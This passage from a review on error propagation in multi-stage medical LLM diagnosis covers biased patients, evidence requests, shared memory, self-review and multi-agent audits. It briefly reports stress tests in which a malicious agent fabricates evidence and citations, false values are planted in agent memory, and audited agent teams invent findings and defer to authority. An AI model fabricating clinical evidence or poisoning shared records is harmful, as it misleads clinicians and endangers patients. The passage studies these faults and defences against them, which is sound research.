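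A major limitation is that the models were barely better than chance at the task itself. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.545, meaning it ranked a patient who needed a ventilator above one who did not 54.5% of the time. A model that reads the measurements better might depend less on its previous answer.

A wrong belief can also come from the patient, before the model has formed any view. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this using 1,273 exam cases, with GPT-4o mini playing the patients. In the ordinary version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a tempting wrong answer, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model being consulted picked one of four answers.

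All six models in the main comparison were less accurate with the insistent patient. GPT-3.5 fell from 64% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, GPT-4o from 82% to 74%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 73% to 66%. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected if errors were random. The best prompt, which told the model to consider all relevant medical aspects, recovered only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Telling models to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six less accurate.

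A second experiment gave the more interesting result on propagation. One model held the conversation, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the transcript and chose the answer. The rows of this table differ only in the conversation that o1-mini read.

| Model that talked to the patient | o1-mini's accuracy, ordinary patient | o1-mini's accuracy, insistent patient |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini itself | 87% | 85% |
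| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 64% |

When o1-mini both took the history and gave the diagnosis, the patient's belief lowered its score by two points. When it diagnosed from GPT-3.5's conversation with the same kind of patient, it scored 21 points lower than it did alone, compared with 9 points lower for ordinary patients. Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's story while taking the history, and that the reinforcement stays in the transcript. Using a different judge for the final answer still raised GPT-3.5's score from 25% to 64%, but it didn't improve GPT-4o's score, which was 74% when it gave its own final answer.

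These figures probably overstate what happens with real patients. The simulated patients picked the most tempting wrong answer and never gave it up, and the researchers describe the design as a stress test. The models were also old by 2026. But in *ROUNDS* (November 2026), which gives models clinical findings over several turns and then a wrong diagnosis from a clinician or a layperson, models still abandoned correct diagnoses without new clinical evidence.

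*ROUNDS* also used written panels of five clinicians. Accuracy rose as more panel members supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority opinion stayed the same. This is a problem for a diagnostic pipeline, because a model may count repeated mentions of pneumonia in Mrs Brandt's record as separate opinions.

### Evidence that never arrives

In the tests with intensive-care patients, the model received the measurements regardless of its earlier conclusions, but a doctor has to request most of them. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to measure on real records how much having to request information lowers models' performance. It used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain, such as appendicitis. Three models based on Llama 2, an open model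 from 2023, either received all the necessary information or had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans.

Having to ask for information lowered average accuracy from 58.8% to 45.5% for one model, from 67.8% to 54.9% for the second and from 65.1% to 53.9% for the third. Doctors who received full information on a subset of 80 patients diagnosed about 90% correctly. The models often gave a diagnosis without asking for a scan. They also had other weaknesses that newer models largely lack. For example, when given a laboratory value with its normal range, they recognised a low result between 27% and 70% of the time. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its drop of 11 to 13 points reflects both poor choices of test and misread results.

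Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, isolated the choice of evidence much better. Ling kept only the 181 of 320 cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record, so a lack of medical knowledge could not explain a failure. The model then started from the initial presentation and requested one fact at a time. After each request, a fresh call to the model made a diagnosis from the facts gathered so far. This call did not include any earlier diagnosis, so an earlier wrong impression could affect the new diagnosis only by leaving useful facts unrequested.

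After three requests, 33.1% of the diagnoses were right. For comparison, the same model picked the facts it considered most useful from the complete record, with the diagnosis withheld. With the first three of those facts, 73.5% of the diagnoses were right. The gap was smaller after twelve requests (52.5% against 77.3%).

Part of the gap comes from the number of facts, because about four in ten requests repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the record. When Ling gave both versions the same number of facts, the figures after three requests were 33.1% and 63.0%, so most of the difference came from which facts the model had. In 65% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact it later ranked first. Ling also added the missing fact to cases the model had misdiagnosed. In 33 cases with complete data, this corrected the diagnosis more often than adding another fact from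 the same record, by 39 percentage points.

The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because it knows the result of every test when looking back, which nobody knows when ordering one. Even a perfect questioner would therefore not close the whole gap. It is also unclear which model produced the main results, since the main text names GPT-5.5 and the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. A smaller comparison on 59 cases found a gap for all four models tested, though one model's gap could have been due to chance.

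Ling's experiment does not show why the model asked for the wrong things, because a model anchored on pneumonia and a model that is bad at planning would both ask for pneumonia tests. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests premature closure more directly. It took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient, then showed the model the evidence it had not waited for. The correct diagnosis then ranked first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. The models could therefore often recognise the right disease when given this evidence, but the new prompt left out their earlier diagnosis, so the result does not show that they would have abandoned it.

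### When the right evidence arrives anyway

If missing evidence causes many of the later errors, models should recover well when they receive the evidence regardless of their earlier answers. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this situation with 21 models, ranging from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model worked through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and answered questions on the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so this is a form of own-output evaluation, but the study had no expert-context run for comparison.

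The models often failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that all of them still reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. They could not have done so if their own mistakes were as persistent as the ASCENT rollout suggests.

The script makes recovery easy because every case follows a fixed order and the test results appear whether or not the model's answers gave any reason to order them. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the senior author, Marc Succi, described the study differently, saying that the model orders its own tests and gets information based on them. That would be a much harder experiment than the one in the journal paper.

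The failure rate also overstates how poor the early answers were. A model failed a question unless it named every correct option and no incorrect ones, so it failed if it listed five of six possible diseases or included one wrong disease. Overall accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%. Many of the failed differentials were therefore probably incomplete rather than wrong, and a model that reaches the correct final diagnosis after an incomplete list has corrected only a small error.

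Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on single answers. Their failure rate can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish lists that are too short from lists that are too long. Cao and Chen also found the opposite fault. Rao's team left optional reasoning settings off, and some models may have seen the cases in training because the cases are public.

Later models still do worse when information comes in pieces. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate with the full case but lost the most accuracy when the information came in sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less. The order of the findings also still matters. *CLIMB* (2026) presents patients who have two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the condition whose findings came first in the consultation,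 even though it was instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

Results for the models of late 2026 suggest that most failures now come from omitted questions or actions rather than from a wrong diagnosis carried forward. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a consultation passes only if the model asks every essential question, takes every required clinical action and gives the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of consultations but passed only 28.8%, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 87.4% and passed 24.3%. In about 62% of its consultations, Claude Opus 5.5 therefore had the right diagnosis but left out something required. A wrong diagnosis could account for failure in at most about 9%. Most of the missing items were actions. A model like this might well recognise Mrs Brandt's embolism but start the anticoagulant without checking her kidney function or her risk of bleeding so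 soon after surgery.

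## Shared patient records: what they keep consistent and what they preserve by mistake

To check a step or return to an earlier one, a system needs a record of the patient information it has gathered. In a simple chain, that record is the conversation so far or a summary of it. More elaborate systems keep a working memory, a shared record of hypotheses, past actions and evidence about the patient that every stage can read and update.

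### How facts drop out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation exceeds that limit, the system has to cut or condense the oldest turns. Ge and colleagues say this is why agents lose important details and end up working from different versions of the same case. If Mrs Brandt mentions her knee operation once, near the start of the interview, it is among the first facts to be lost.

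Summaries lose facts because the writer has to decide what matters before knowing what later stages will need. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that remember long, non-medical conversations containing text and images. In one test, the researchers replaced a time saving of "20–40%" in a stored note with "a significant amount". When asked for the figure, the assistant repeated the altered wording. The assistant then reviewed its answer and found nothing wrong, because the answer matched the note.

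They also traced the ordinary failures of a small model by replacing the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checking whether the answer became correct. This located the source of 394 of 467 failures. Only 38% of those began when the model wrote its answer, while 34% began when the system retrieved notes for the question, 18% when it wrote the notes and 10% when it merged them.

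In a structured record, a blank next to "recent surgery" shows that nobody asked, whereas a summary that omits surgery looks the same whether nobody asked or the answer was no. But a model has to fill in the record, and it can lose facts in doing so. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured memory, STAM, with giving the model the patient's raw record. On 496 questions about long care histories, GPT-5 scored 63% with the raw record and 53% with STAM, even though the raw record was too long to include in full for 329 of the questions and lost its oldest entries. GPT-5 also did better with the raw record on two of the other three question sets. A small Qwen model did better with STAM on two of the four sets.

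### The two memories in ClinicalAgents

ClinicalAgents, the system that Ge and colleagues built, has one memory for the current patient and another for general medical knowledge. The working memory at step t has three parts:

M(t) = ⟨E(t), H(t), τ(t)⟩

E is the evidence, such as symptoms and test results. H is the set of diagnostic hypotheses, and τ is the list of actions taken so far. After Mrs Brandt's X-ray, E contains her breathlessness, pain, cough, temperature and pulse, and the shadow on the lung. H contains pneumonia, and τ contains the interview and the X-ray.

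The orchestrator, a language model that chooses the next action, updates the record after each step:

E(t) = E(t−1) ∪ E(new)

H(t) = UpdateHyp(H(t−1), H(new))

The symbol ∪ means union, so the new evidence set contains everything in the old set plus everything just learned. The paper does not define UpdateHyp, but hypotheses can evidently leave the list, because in one worked case the system excludes anaemia after a blood count.

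The second memory, called experience memory, holds medical guidelines and past cases and stays fixed while the system works. Each case includes the evidence, diagnosis and treatment. The cases are the text-only part of MedChain, roughly 9,100 patients, so any errors left in them can influence the system's standard for normal practice.

At each step, the system searches both stores using the current evidence and hypotheses together. The guideline search returns background knowledge. The case search supports a score for evidence that is probably missing. For a possible item of evidence e, such as a leg examination, the score is

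Imp(e) = (1/n) × Σ sim(i) × [e is in case i] × [e is not in E(t)]

Here n is the number of past cases retrieved, and sim(i) is the similarity between case i and the current patient. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The system flags every item whose score exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose the search for cases similar to Mrs Brandt's returns five. Four are pneumonia cases with similarities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and all four include a sputum culture. The fifth, an embolism case with a similarity of 0.6, is the only one that includes a leg examination. The sputum culture scores 3.0/5, or 0.60, and the leg examination scores 0.6/5, or 0.12. With a threshold of 0.3, the system requests the sputum culture but not the leg examination.

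The word "pneumonia" in the search helped bring up those cases. If H had also contained embolism, the search might have returned three embolism cases with similarities of 0.7, and the leg examination would have scored 0.42. The score is therefore most useful when the right disease is already on the list. Still, adding both memories to a plain chain raised its average MedChain score from 0.45 to 0.48.

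### A false finding stays in the record

The union rule has the advantage of keeping every true finding, but it also keeps every false one. Suppose an agent fills in Mrs Brandt's examination from a template and enters "leg examination: calves normal", although nobody looked at her legs. An hour later, a nurse measures her calves and finds the left one swollen. The evidence set now contains both findings, with nothing to show that the first is false, and the diagnosing model has to choose between them.

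If the nurse never measures the legs, the false template entry does more harm than a gap would, because the system could have flagged a gap. The entry puts a leg examination in E, so the last bracket in the formula is 0. This makes the score 0, however many similar patients had their legs examined.

ClinicalAgents may have another chance to remove a false finding when it returns to an earlier stage. The orchestrator then updates the working memory following an instruction, and a language model could delete the finding during that update. But the paper does not specify what the update may change, and missing evidence triggers the return, so a false finding that looks complete would not trigger it.

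Keeping both findings helps only if a later stage detects the conflict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of general-purpose agent systems. In 90% of the failures of one system, Magentic-One, the agents did not use evidence in the run that contradicted the error. Across the failures studied, the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error began. Misread observations seemed to take longer to show symptoms than invented facts (a median of 8.5 steps against 5), though there were only ten misreadings.

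### Consistent and wrong

Cross-stage consistency means that statements about the same patient agree from one stage to the next. The simplest kind is keeping facts unchanged. If the history mentions a knee operation, the diagnosis stage should still include it, with the same knee and date. The order of events should also stay the same, so that a temperature taken before paracetamol is not mistaken for the latest one. The treatment should also follow from the diagnosis, so an embolism should not be treated with antibiotics alone.

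Ge and colleagues report a failure that shows how the timeline can cause problems. The patient had advanced cervical cancer, and the opening description included hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen with urine that cannot drain), which was also one of the correct final diagnoses. ClinicalAgents still left it on the list of unresolved hypotheses because the case file had no scan to confirm it. Asking for a new scan was sensible if the earlier finding was old, but the published definition of the working memory has no field for dates, so a later stage may be unable to tell how old the finding is.

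A record can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Mrs Brandt's cough, temperature and lung shadow appear unchanged at every stage, the events are in order, and antibiotics suit the recorded diagnosis of pneumonia, but the correct diagnosis is embolism. Enforcing consistency could make the record less accurate. If one agent writes "embolism" and three write "pneumonia", a majority vote removes the only correct entry.

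To test whether wrong entries persist in memory, Jiang and colleagues planted plausible false values in notes, let the conversation continue, and compared the results with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values remained. The assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless edit, and in 97% of the wrong answers it quoted the altered note as evidence. Removing a fact did less damage than falsifying it, with 28% of answers wrong, compared with 3% after the harmless edit.

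When nothing else in memory contained the right value, false values led to wrong answers 71% of the time, compared with 12% when another note or image still contained it. This protection depends on the other source being independent, which is hard to guarantee when all agents read the same record. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested what happens when agents can no longer read the shared memory. For one family of models, reading the record had mostly made the agents repeat what was in it. Without access, they proposed 2.2 statements per run for the record, down from 8.3, while the total number of false entries barely changed, from 28 to 27.

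A correct answer doesn't prove that the shared record behind it is accurate. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) describes records containing wrong information that doesn't affect the answer to the first question but causes problems when the records are used later. In a medical example, the correct information led to a diagnosis of Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, while the misleading version shifted the diagnosis towards type 1 diabetes and changed the treatment plan.

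### Tracing a wrong answer to its stage

Jiang and colleagues first tried to repair 215 failures by telling the model that its answer was wrong, giving it the full history of the relevant notes and asking it to name the faulty stage. In the first round, it named the answer stage 74% of the time. The repairs recovered 32% of the failures, excluding yes-or-no questions. Asking the model to answer again, with more careful analysis, recovered 31%.

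Checking one stage at a time recovered 60%. In the final version of MemDoctor, the model lists the facts that the question requires and looks for each one in the notes used for the answer. If a fact is missing, it searches the notes that were not retrieved, then earlier versions of the notes. If the fact is in none of them, the model concludes that the error arose when the note was first written, and rewrites the note from the original conversation. The system accepts a claim about where a fact is only if it can find the fact there.

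In Mrs Brandt's case, a reviewer who sees "pneumonia" next to a cough, a temperature and normal calves may blame the diagnosis stage, but a new diagnosis from the same record would probably be pneumonia again. A stage-by-stage check would instead compare the entry about her calves with its source. This would catch the error if the examination notes mention swelling that the record left out. If the template entry is itself the source, the check would find no discrepancy. In MemDoctor's tests with planted false values, the model detected no error in two thirds of cases until it was told its answer was wrong.

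The 60% figure also applies only to answers already known to be wrong. In the main test, a smaller model was not told which answers were wrong and had to check them all. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether the doctor or the model made the mistake. DxDirector-7B is a small language model that runs a diagnosis from the first complaint and prompts physicians to do the examinations and tests it cannot do. Its final record lists every step separately, marks whether the model or a physician supplied it, and attaches medical literature to the model's steps.

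To test this record, Xu and colleagues took 1,500 cases that all the models had diagnosed correctly and had another model rewrite random steps to contradict the facts of the case. GPT-4o then judged whether the physician, the model or both were at fault. Using records from models other than DxDirector, it recognised 78 to 81% of the physicians' errors but only 49 to 53% of the models' errors, and it was wrong in about four in ten of the cases where it faulted the physician. Xu and colleagues report that DxDirector's record gave the best results for every type of error.

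The comparison changed the model as well as the format, so it doesn't show how much the labels contributed. A planted contradiction is also easier to spot than a mistake that fits the rest of the record. An attached article can confirm that pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, but not that it caused the shadows on Mrs Brandt's. If the model never requests a leg examination, the itemised record contains no false step to trace. Few studies test this kind of record, and Fan and colleagues found that medical agent research evaluates whether evidence can be traced less consistently than it evaluates task performance.

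### Which layouts spread errors

How far a false entry spreads also depends on which agents can read and write it. *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of connecting five agents. In a shared pool, all agents read and write one common discussion. In a centralised team, they report to a leader. In a layered team, each layer passes its output to the next. A decentralised team has no leader and no common pool.

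The researchers gave each team harmful medical requests and replaced one agent with a malicious one, which invented citations, fabricated evidence and claimed expert agreement. A language model graded the safety of the responses using the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The table shows how much the average score fell when the malicious agent was present.

| Layout | Fall in score, opening of the response | Fall in score, full response |
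|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Centralised | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Layered | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Decentralised | 2.6% | 2.7% |

These results are about sabotage and compliance with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about unintentional mistakes in diagnosis. The grading also differed between layouts. The grader scored the whole discussion, including the malicious agent's own messages, for the shared pool and the decentralised team, but only the verdict of the leader or final agent for the other two. The difference between the shared pool and the decentralised team, which is also the largest, is therefore more reliable than differences between layouts graded in different ways. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes a method for ordinary errors that measures how each agent responds to wrong input and combines these responses to predict the whole team's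 behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that blocked the malicious agent from writing to the shared pool and deleted its earlier contributions. The score recovered to within 2.4% of its normal level. For an honest mistake, the system has to withdraw only the wrong entry, because the agent that entered "calves normal" may also have entered Mrs Brandt's pulse correctly.

### Dates, doubts and withdrawals

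Each entry needs two dates, one for when somebody wrote it and one for when it was true. A note written today about how Mrs Brandt's legs looked last month should not replace this morning's measurement. STAM keeps current facts in one store and moves outdated ones to another, with the reason for the change and a link to the newer fact. Haghifam and colleagues found that it correctly linked 53.9% of the pairs in which a new fact replaced an old one, compared with 28.6% for fixed rules.

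If the system moves a false finding such as "calves normal" to the history store as outdated, the swelling will look new. A finding that was never true therefore needs a separate status, such as "withdrawn". Doubtful entries also need a label. ClinicalAgents can mark information as unresolved when it is missing from the case file, and the same could apply to a template entry that nobody has confirmed. Models often drop hedged wording when they summarise, so a separate field that the software copies unchanged is probably safer than a "possibly" in the text.

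Withdrawing a finding should also mean reconsidering the conclusions that depended on it. If "calves normal" led to "low risk of a clot", and that led to "no CT scan needed", removing only the first entry leaves the decision against the scan in place. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. *PACMI* (2026) builds on truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each conclusion and retract it only when none of those reasons still holds. PACMI also keeps retracted entries available for questions about the past. In medicine, this would let a doctor see why somebody decided against a scan.

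The difficult part is knowing which conclusions depend on which facts. In PACMI's test, annotations supplied these links. In *TRACE* (2026), one model step suggests which earlier statements a new observation might invalidate and another checks each suggestion, but this can miss dependencies. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the reasons from a conversation while seeing only part of the memory. Mem0, a general memory system for agents, can update or delete a fact but, according to *Grounded Continuation* (2026), has no way to record which conclusions the fact supports.

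In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) tested the withdrawal of information from real intensive-care records, using two small language models. Chu added another patient's pharmacy record to each file, then revoked it as misfiled. The software removed the document and everything derived from it, and none of the 288 medication lists written afterwards contained the drug from that record. This was expected, because the drug no longer appeared in the text given to the models. The result confirms that the software worked, but it does not show that a model would ignore a withdrawn fact that was still in its input.

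Re-reading the current documents was often better than relying on a stored memory. On the short records of patients set aside for the final test, building and repairing a memory used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as re-reading. In another test, Chu changed the strength of one drug for each of 13 patients. The model picked up the new value for all 13 when it re-read the documents, but for only eight or nine when it used a repaired or rebuilt memory, although the new value was in the text each time. With so few patients, the differences in overall success were not statistically significant. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but re-reading only the relevant documents still used the fewest.

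Mrs Brandt's file is short enough for a system to re-read before it prescribes anything. Re-reading would find her knee operation if an interview note mentions it and the summary does not, but it would not correct the entry about her calves, because the examination note itself contains the false finding.

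## When a model reviews its own reasoning, or other agents review it

Before anyone treats Mrs Brandt for pneumonia, the system can have a reviewer check the diagnosis. The cheapest reviewer is the same model prompted a second time, and the next cheapest is another instance of it with a different role. Either can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When a check helps

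Suppose a share p of a stage's outputs are wrong. A verifier flags a share s of the wrong outputs, and the system repairs a share c of the errors flagged. The verifier also flags a share f of the correct outputs (false alarms), and the system changes a share d of those to a wrong answer. The check then changes the share of correct outputs by

p·s·c − (1 − p)·f·d

A hypothetical verifier flags 60% of wrong outputs (s = 0.6) and repairs half of those it flags (c = 0.5). It also flags 10% of correct outputs (f = 0.1) and spoils 40% of those (d = 0.4). If 30% of outputs are wrong, it repairs 9 in every 100 outputs and spoils 2.8, so accuracy rises by 6.2 percentage points. If only 10% are wrong, it repairs 3 and spoils 3.6, so accuracy falls by 0.6 points. Repairs and new errors balance when the proportion of wrong outputs, p, equals f·d/(s·c + f·d), which is about 12% here. A check that helped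 an older model can therefore harm a newer one that makes fewer mistakes.

The products s·c and f·d are the recovery rate and slip rate of the review stage. If they stay constant, repeated reviews move accuracy towards 0.30/0.34, or 88%. A system that starts at 70% reaches 76%, 80% and 83% after one, two and three reviews, while one that starts at 95% drops to 93% after the first. The weaker system's second and third figures are optimistic, because the errors left after one review are mostly those the reviewer could not detect or repair.

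Measured rates are available for two systems described earlier. The critic in Barrak's three-stage pipeline corrected about 27% of wrong answers and made about 1% of right ones wrong, so it would help whenever more than about 4% of the answers it receives are wrong. In MemDoctor, the smaller model that checked all its answers against its notes corrected 20% of wrong answers and made 3.5% of right ones wrong, so checking would help whenever more than about 15% of its initial answers were wrong.

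The formula weights every error equally, but some errors are more dangerous than others. Correcting a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia to embolism could save Mrs Brandt's life, while changing a correct diagnosis of embolism to pneumonia could kill another patient. Two verifiers with the same net gain can therefore differ greatly in safety.

### A model reviewing its own answers

Reflexion and Self-Refine, two methods from 2023, prompt a model to criticise its own answer and then revise it. However, *Reflective Recovery* (2026) reports that models often miss their own mistakes in multi-step problems, and that self-correction can lower scores on harder benchmarks. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that existing methods can change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right when the model has no outside information about which answers are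 wrong. The paper's own method, which divides the reasoning into steps and restarts from the last one judged correct, still produced a net gain.

Better models may also be worse at repairing their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests this is because a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. If so, s·c falls as p falls. In the example above, lowering s·c from 0.30 to 0.18 at p = 0.1 increases the loss from 0.6 points to 1.8.

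*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of self-review in medicine. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. The questions came from MedQA (US licensing questions), HeadQA (Spanish specialist exam questions) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). Each model was then prompted to check its own answer and reasoning for factual errors or logical flaws. It could keep its answer or write a new one, for up to ten rounds.

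| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, before and after review | GPT-4o-mini, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8%, 88.8% | 74.8%, 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4%, 90.6% | 79.1%, 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8%, 69.0% | 71.6%, 69.6% |

The largest change is a net 15 questions, and the paper gives no significance tests, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Accuracy usually levelled off after a few rounds, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down.

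PubMedQA lost the most from GPT-4o's review, although it had the most errors to repair and so should have gained the most if the review had the same four rates everywhere. The rates evidently depend on the kind of question, so a reviewer that helps with licensing questions may not help with other kinds. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models misread the evidence in the abstracts and that reviewing their own reasoning does not easily correct this.

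GPT-4o also revised few of its first answers, accepting more than 85% on each question set. On PubMedQA, 146 of its 500 first answers were wrong, but it revised fewer than 75 answers in total. Even if every answer it revised was wrong, it accepted nearly half of its wrong answers.

### Do reasoning models review themselves better?

GPT-4o, released in 2024, does not reason at length before it answers. Newer reasoning models do, and they often re-examine their work without a prompt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes correction after a visible error, such as a contradiction or a failed calculation, from correction prompted by doubt alone. Correction prompted by doubt was regular in reasoning models and largely absent in ordinary ones. Correction after a visible error was still more common, but it can't start if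 the error causes no contradiction. For example, if Mrs Brandt's record lists her calves as normal, a diagnosis of pneumonia contradicts nothing in it.

Models often re-examine their reasoning without changing their answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) analysed eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. It found that once a model had reached a candidate answer, its further reasoning mostly repeated or justified that answer and seldom changed it. Training on examples with more reflection improved accuracy, but by making the first answer right more often. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) also found that most rechecks within a model's reasoning confirm the earlier result.

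*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. Prompting the model to reflect more specifically, for example on what caused the failure and what might have happened otherwise, did help. But the researchers used this prompt on answers they already knew were wrong, and a real system lacks that information.

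A review that nearly always confirms the answer has a low s and probably a low f in the formula, so it does little good or harm. It still takes time, and a doctor who reads "checked twice" may trust the answer more than is justified. These studies mainly concern mathematics, where a model can at least redo a calculation, but it has no similar calculation to redo when reviewing whether Mrs Brandt has a clot.

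### Six medical teams under audit

A second agent can help if it notices things the first one missed. But most medical multi-agent systems assign several roles to one underlying model, and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. A "radiologist" and a "surgeon" that share a model may differ in little more than their instructions.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAgentAudit, a method for examining what happens inside such teams. The researchers ran six published systems, including MedAgents and MDAgents, on three sets of text questions and three of image questions, with four models for each type of question. All agents in a run used the same model. Each combination of system, question set and model received 100 questions, which made 14,400 cases. The researchers also gave the same questions to each model working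 alone.

In 144 comparisons, the team beat the single model 57 times, tied 17 times and lost 70 times. These results look close to what the net-gain formula would predict.

| Single model's accuracy | Comparisons | Team better | Equal | Team worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 42 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| 70% to 89% | 72 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| 90% or more | 30 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

Chance explains part of this pattern. Each score is based on about 100 questions, and the same single-model score is the baseline for all six teams. If that score is low by chance, all six teams look better by comparison. Still, the strongest models gained little. GPT-5.2 alone scored 77% on PubMedQA, and the six teams built from it scored between 67% and 72%.

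The researchers then looked for ten kinds of failure in the teams' discussions. They defined these by having a language model label 720 discussion logs and two clinical experts merge its labels into a list. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, audited each discussion at fixed points, judging whether a given failure had occurred, without affecting the team's work.

The most common failure was repetition. The auditor found that in 98.4% of cases, agents at some point restated earlier views without adding evidence or correcting anything. Repetition is not always harmful, since the repeated diagnosis may be correct, but it means that agreement among three agents is little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. In 16.6% of cases, an agent reported a finding that the case did not support, and such findings often remained in later rounds. In one pathology case, an agent began with the right answer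 but misread a specimen label as a surgical clamp. The others built on that description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer.

In 28.8% of cases, the deciding agent showed authority bias, accepting a claim because of who made it or how expert it sounded, without checking the case. The rate was 35% when a team first combined its agents' opinions, 63% the second time and 69% the third. The extra rounds may not cause the increase, because several of the systems stop once their agents agree, so the cases that reach a third round are mostly disputed ones.

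In 5.1% of cases, the team dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong majority. In one of them, a radiology agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a brain scan were enlarged, but two others called them normal, and so did the team's summary. The risk to a correct minority view is higher than 5.1%, because that figure also counts cases in which no agent dissented. In later rounds, where disagreement is more common, the rate was 17% to 19%. If one agent suggested that Mrs Brandt had a clot and two others suggested pneumonia, the team could well report pneumonia as its consensus.

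### What the auditor gets wrong

Zhu and colleagues checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, 20 positive and 20 negative for each kind of failure. Three clinicians reviewed each instance without seeing the auditor's verdict. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings and found failures in six of the 200 instances that the auditor had passed.

False alarms were more common for some of the most striking results. Clinicians upheld 13 of 20 findings of authority bias, 14 of 20 of suppressed minority opinions and 13 of 20 of unsupported observations. If 35% of all authority bias findings were wrong, as in this sample, the share of cases affected would fall from 29% to about 19%. This correction is rough because the clinicians judged single steps, while the published rate counts whole cases. Clinicians upheld 17 of 20 findings of repetition, so that problem would still be very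 common after a similar correction.

The clinicians often disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement beyond chance was below 0.5 for authority bias and for suppressed minority opinions. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a deciding agent trusted the radiologist's title or argument.

The auditor's reported sensitivity of 0.965 is probably too high for rare failures, because half the validation sample consisted of positive findings. If the auditor flagged 5% of cases and missed a failure in 3% of the rest, the missed failures would number more than half the flagged cases, some of which would be false alarms. An auditor like this can be used to compare systems, but a system that reopened a diagnosis after every flag would often do so unnecessarily.

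### Agreement, voting and joint reports

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, examined a simple debate in which three instances of Qwen 2.5 72B answered a medical question separately, read each other's answers and then answered again, with the final answer decided by majority vote. The debate changed accuracy by 0.4 points on 500 MedQA questions and not at all on 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, a harder set with more answer options.

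The three instances also agreed for different reasons. In the paper's example, all three recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible mechanisms. After the debate, agents that chose the same answer contradicted each other less often, though their reasoning became slightly less similar. The fall in contradictions is less certain because Wang and Yang left out the 14% to 15% of questions that had no majority answer after the debate. Counting all of these as contradictions reverses the result.

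They then required each agent to support its claims with a named medical fact and to state whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. This made the agents' reasoning much more alike, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower on both question sets, a difference that could be due to chance.

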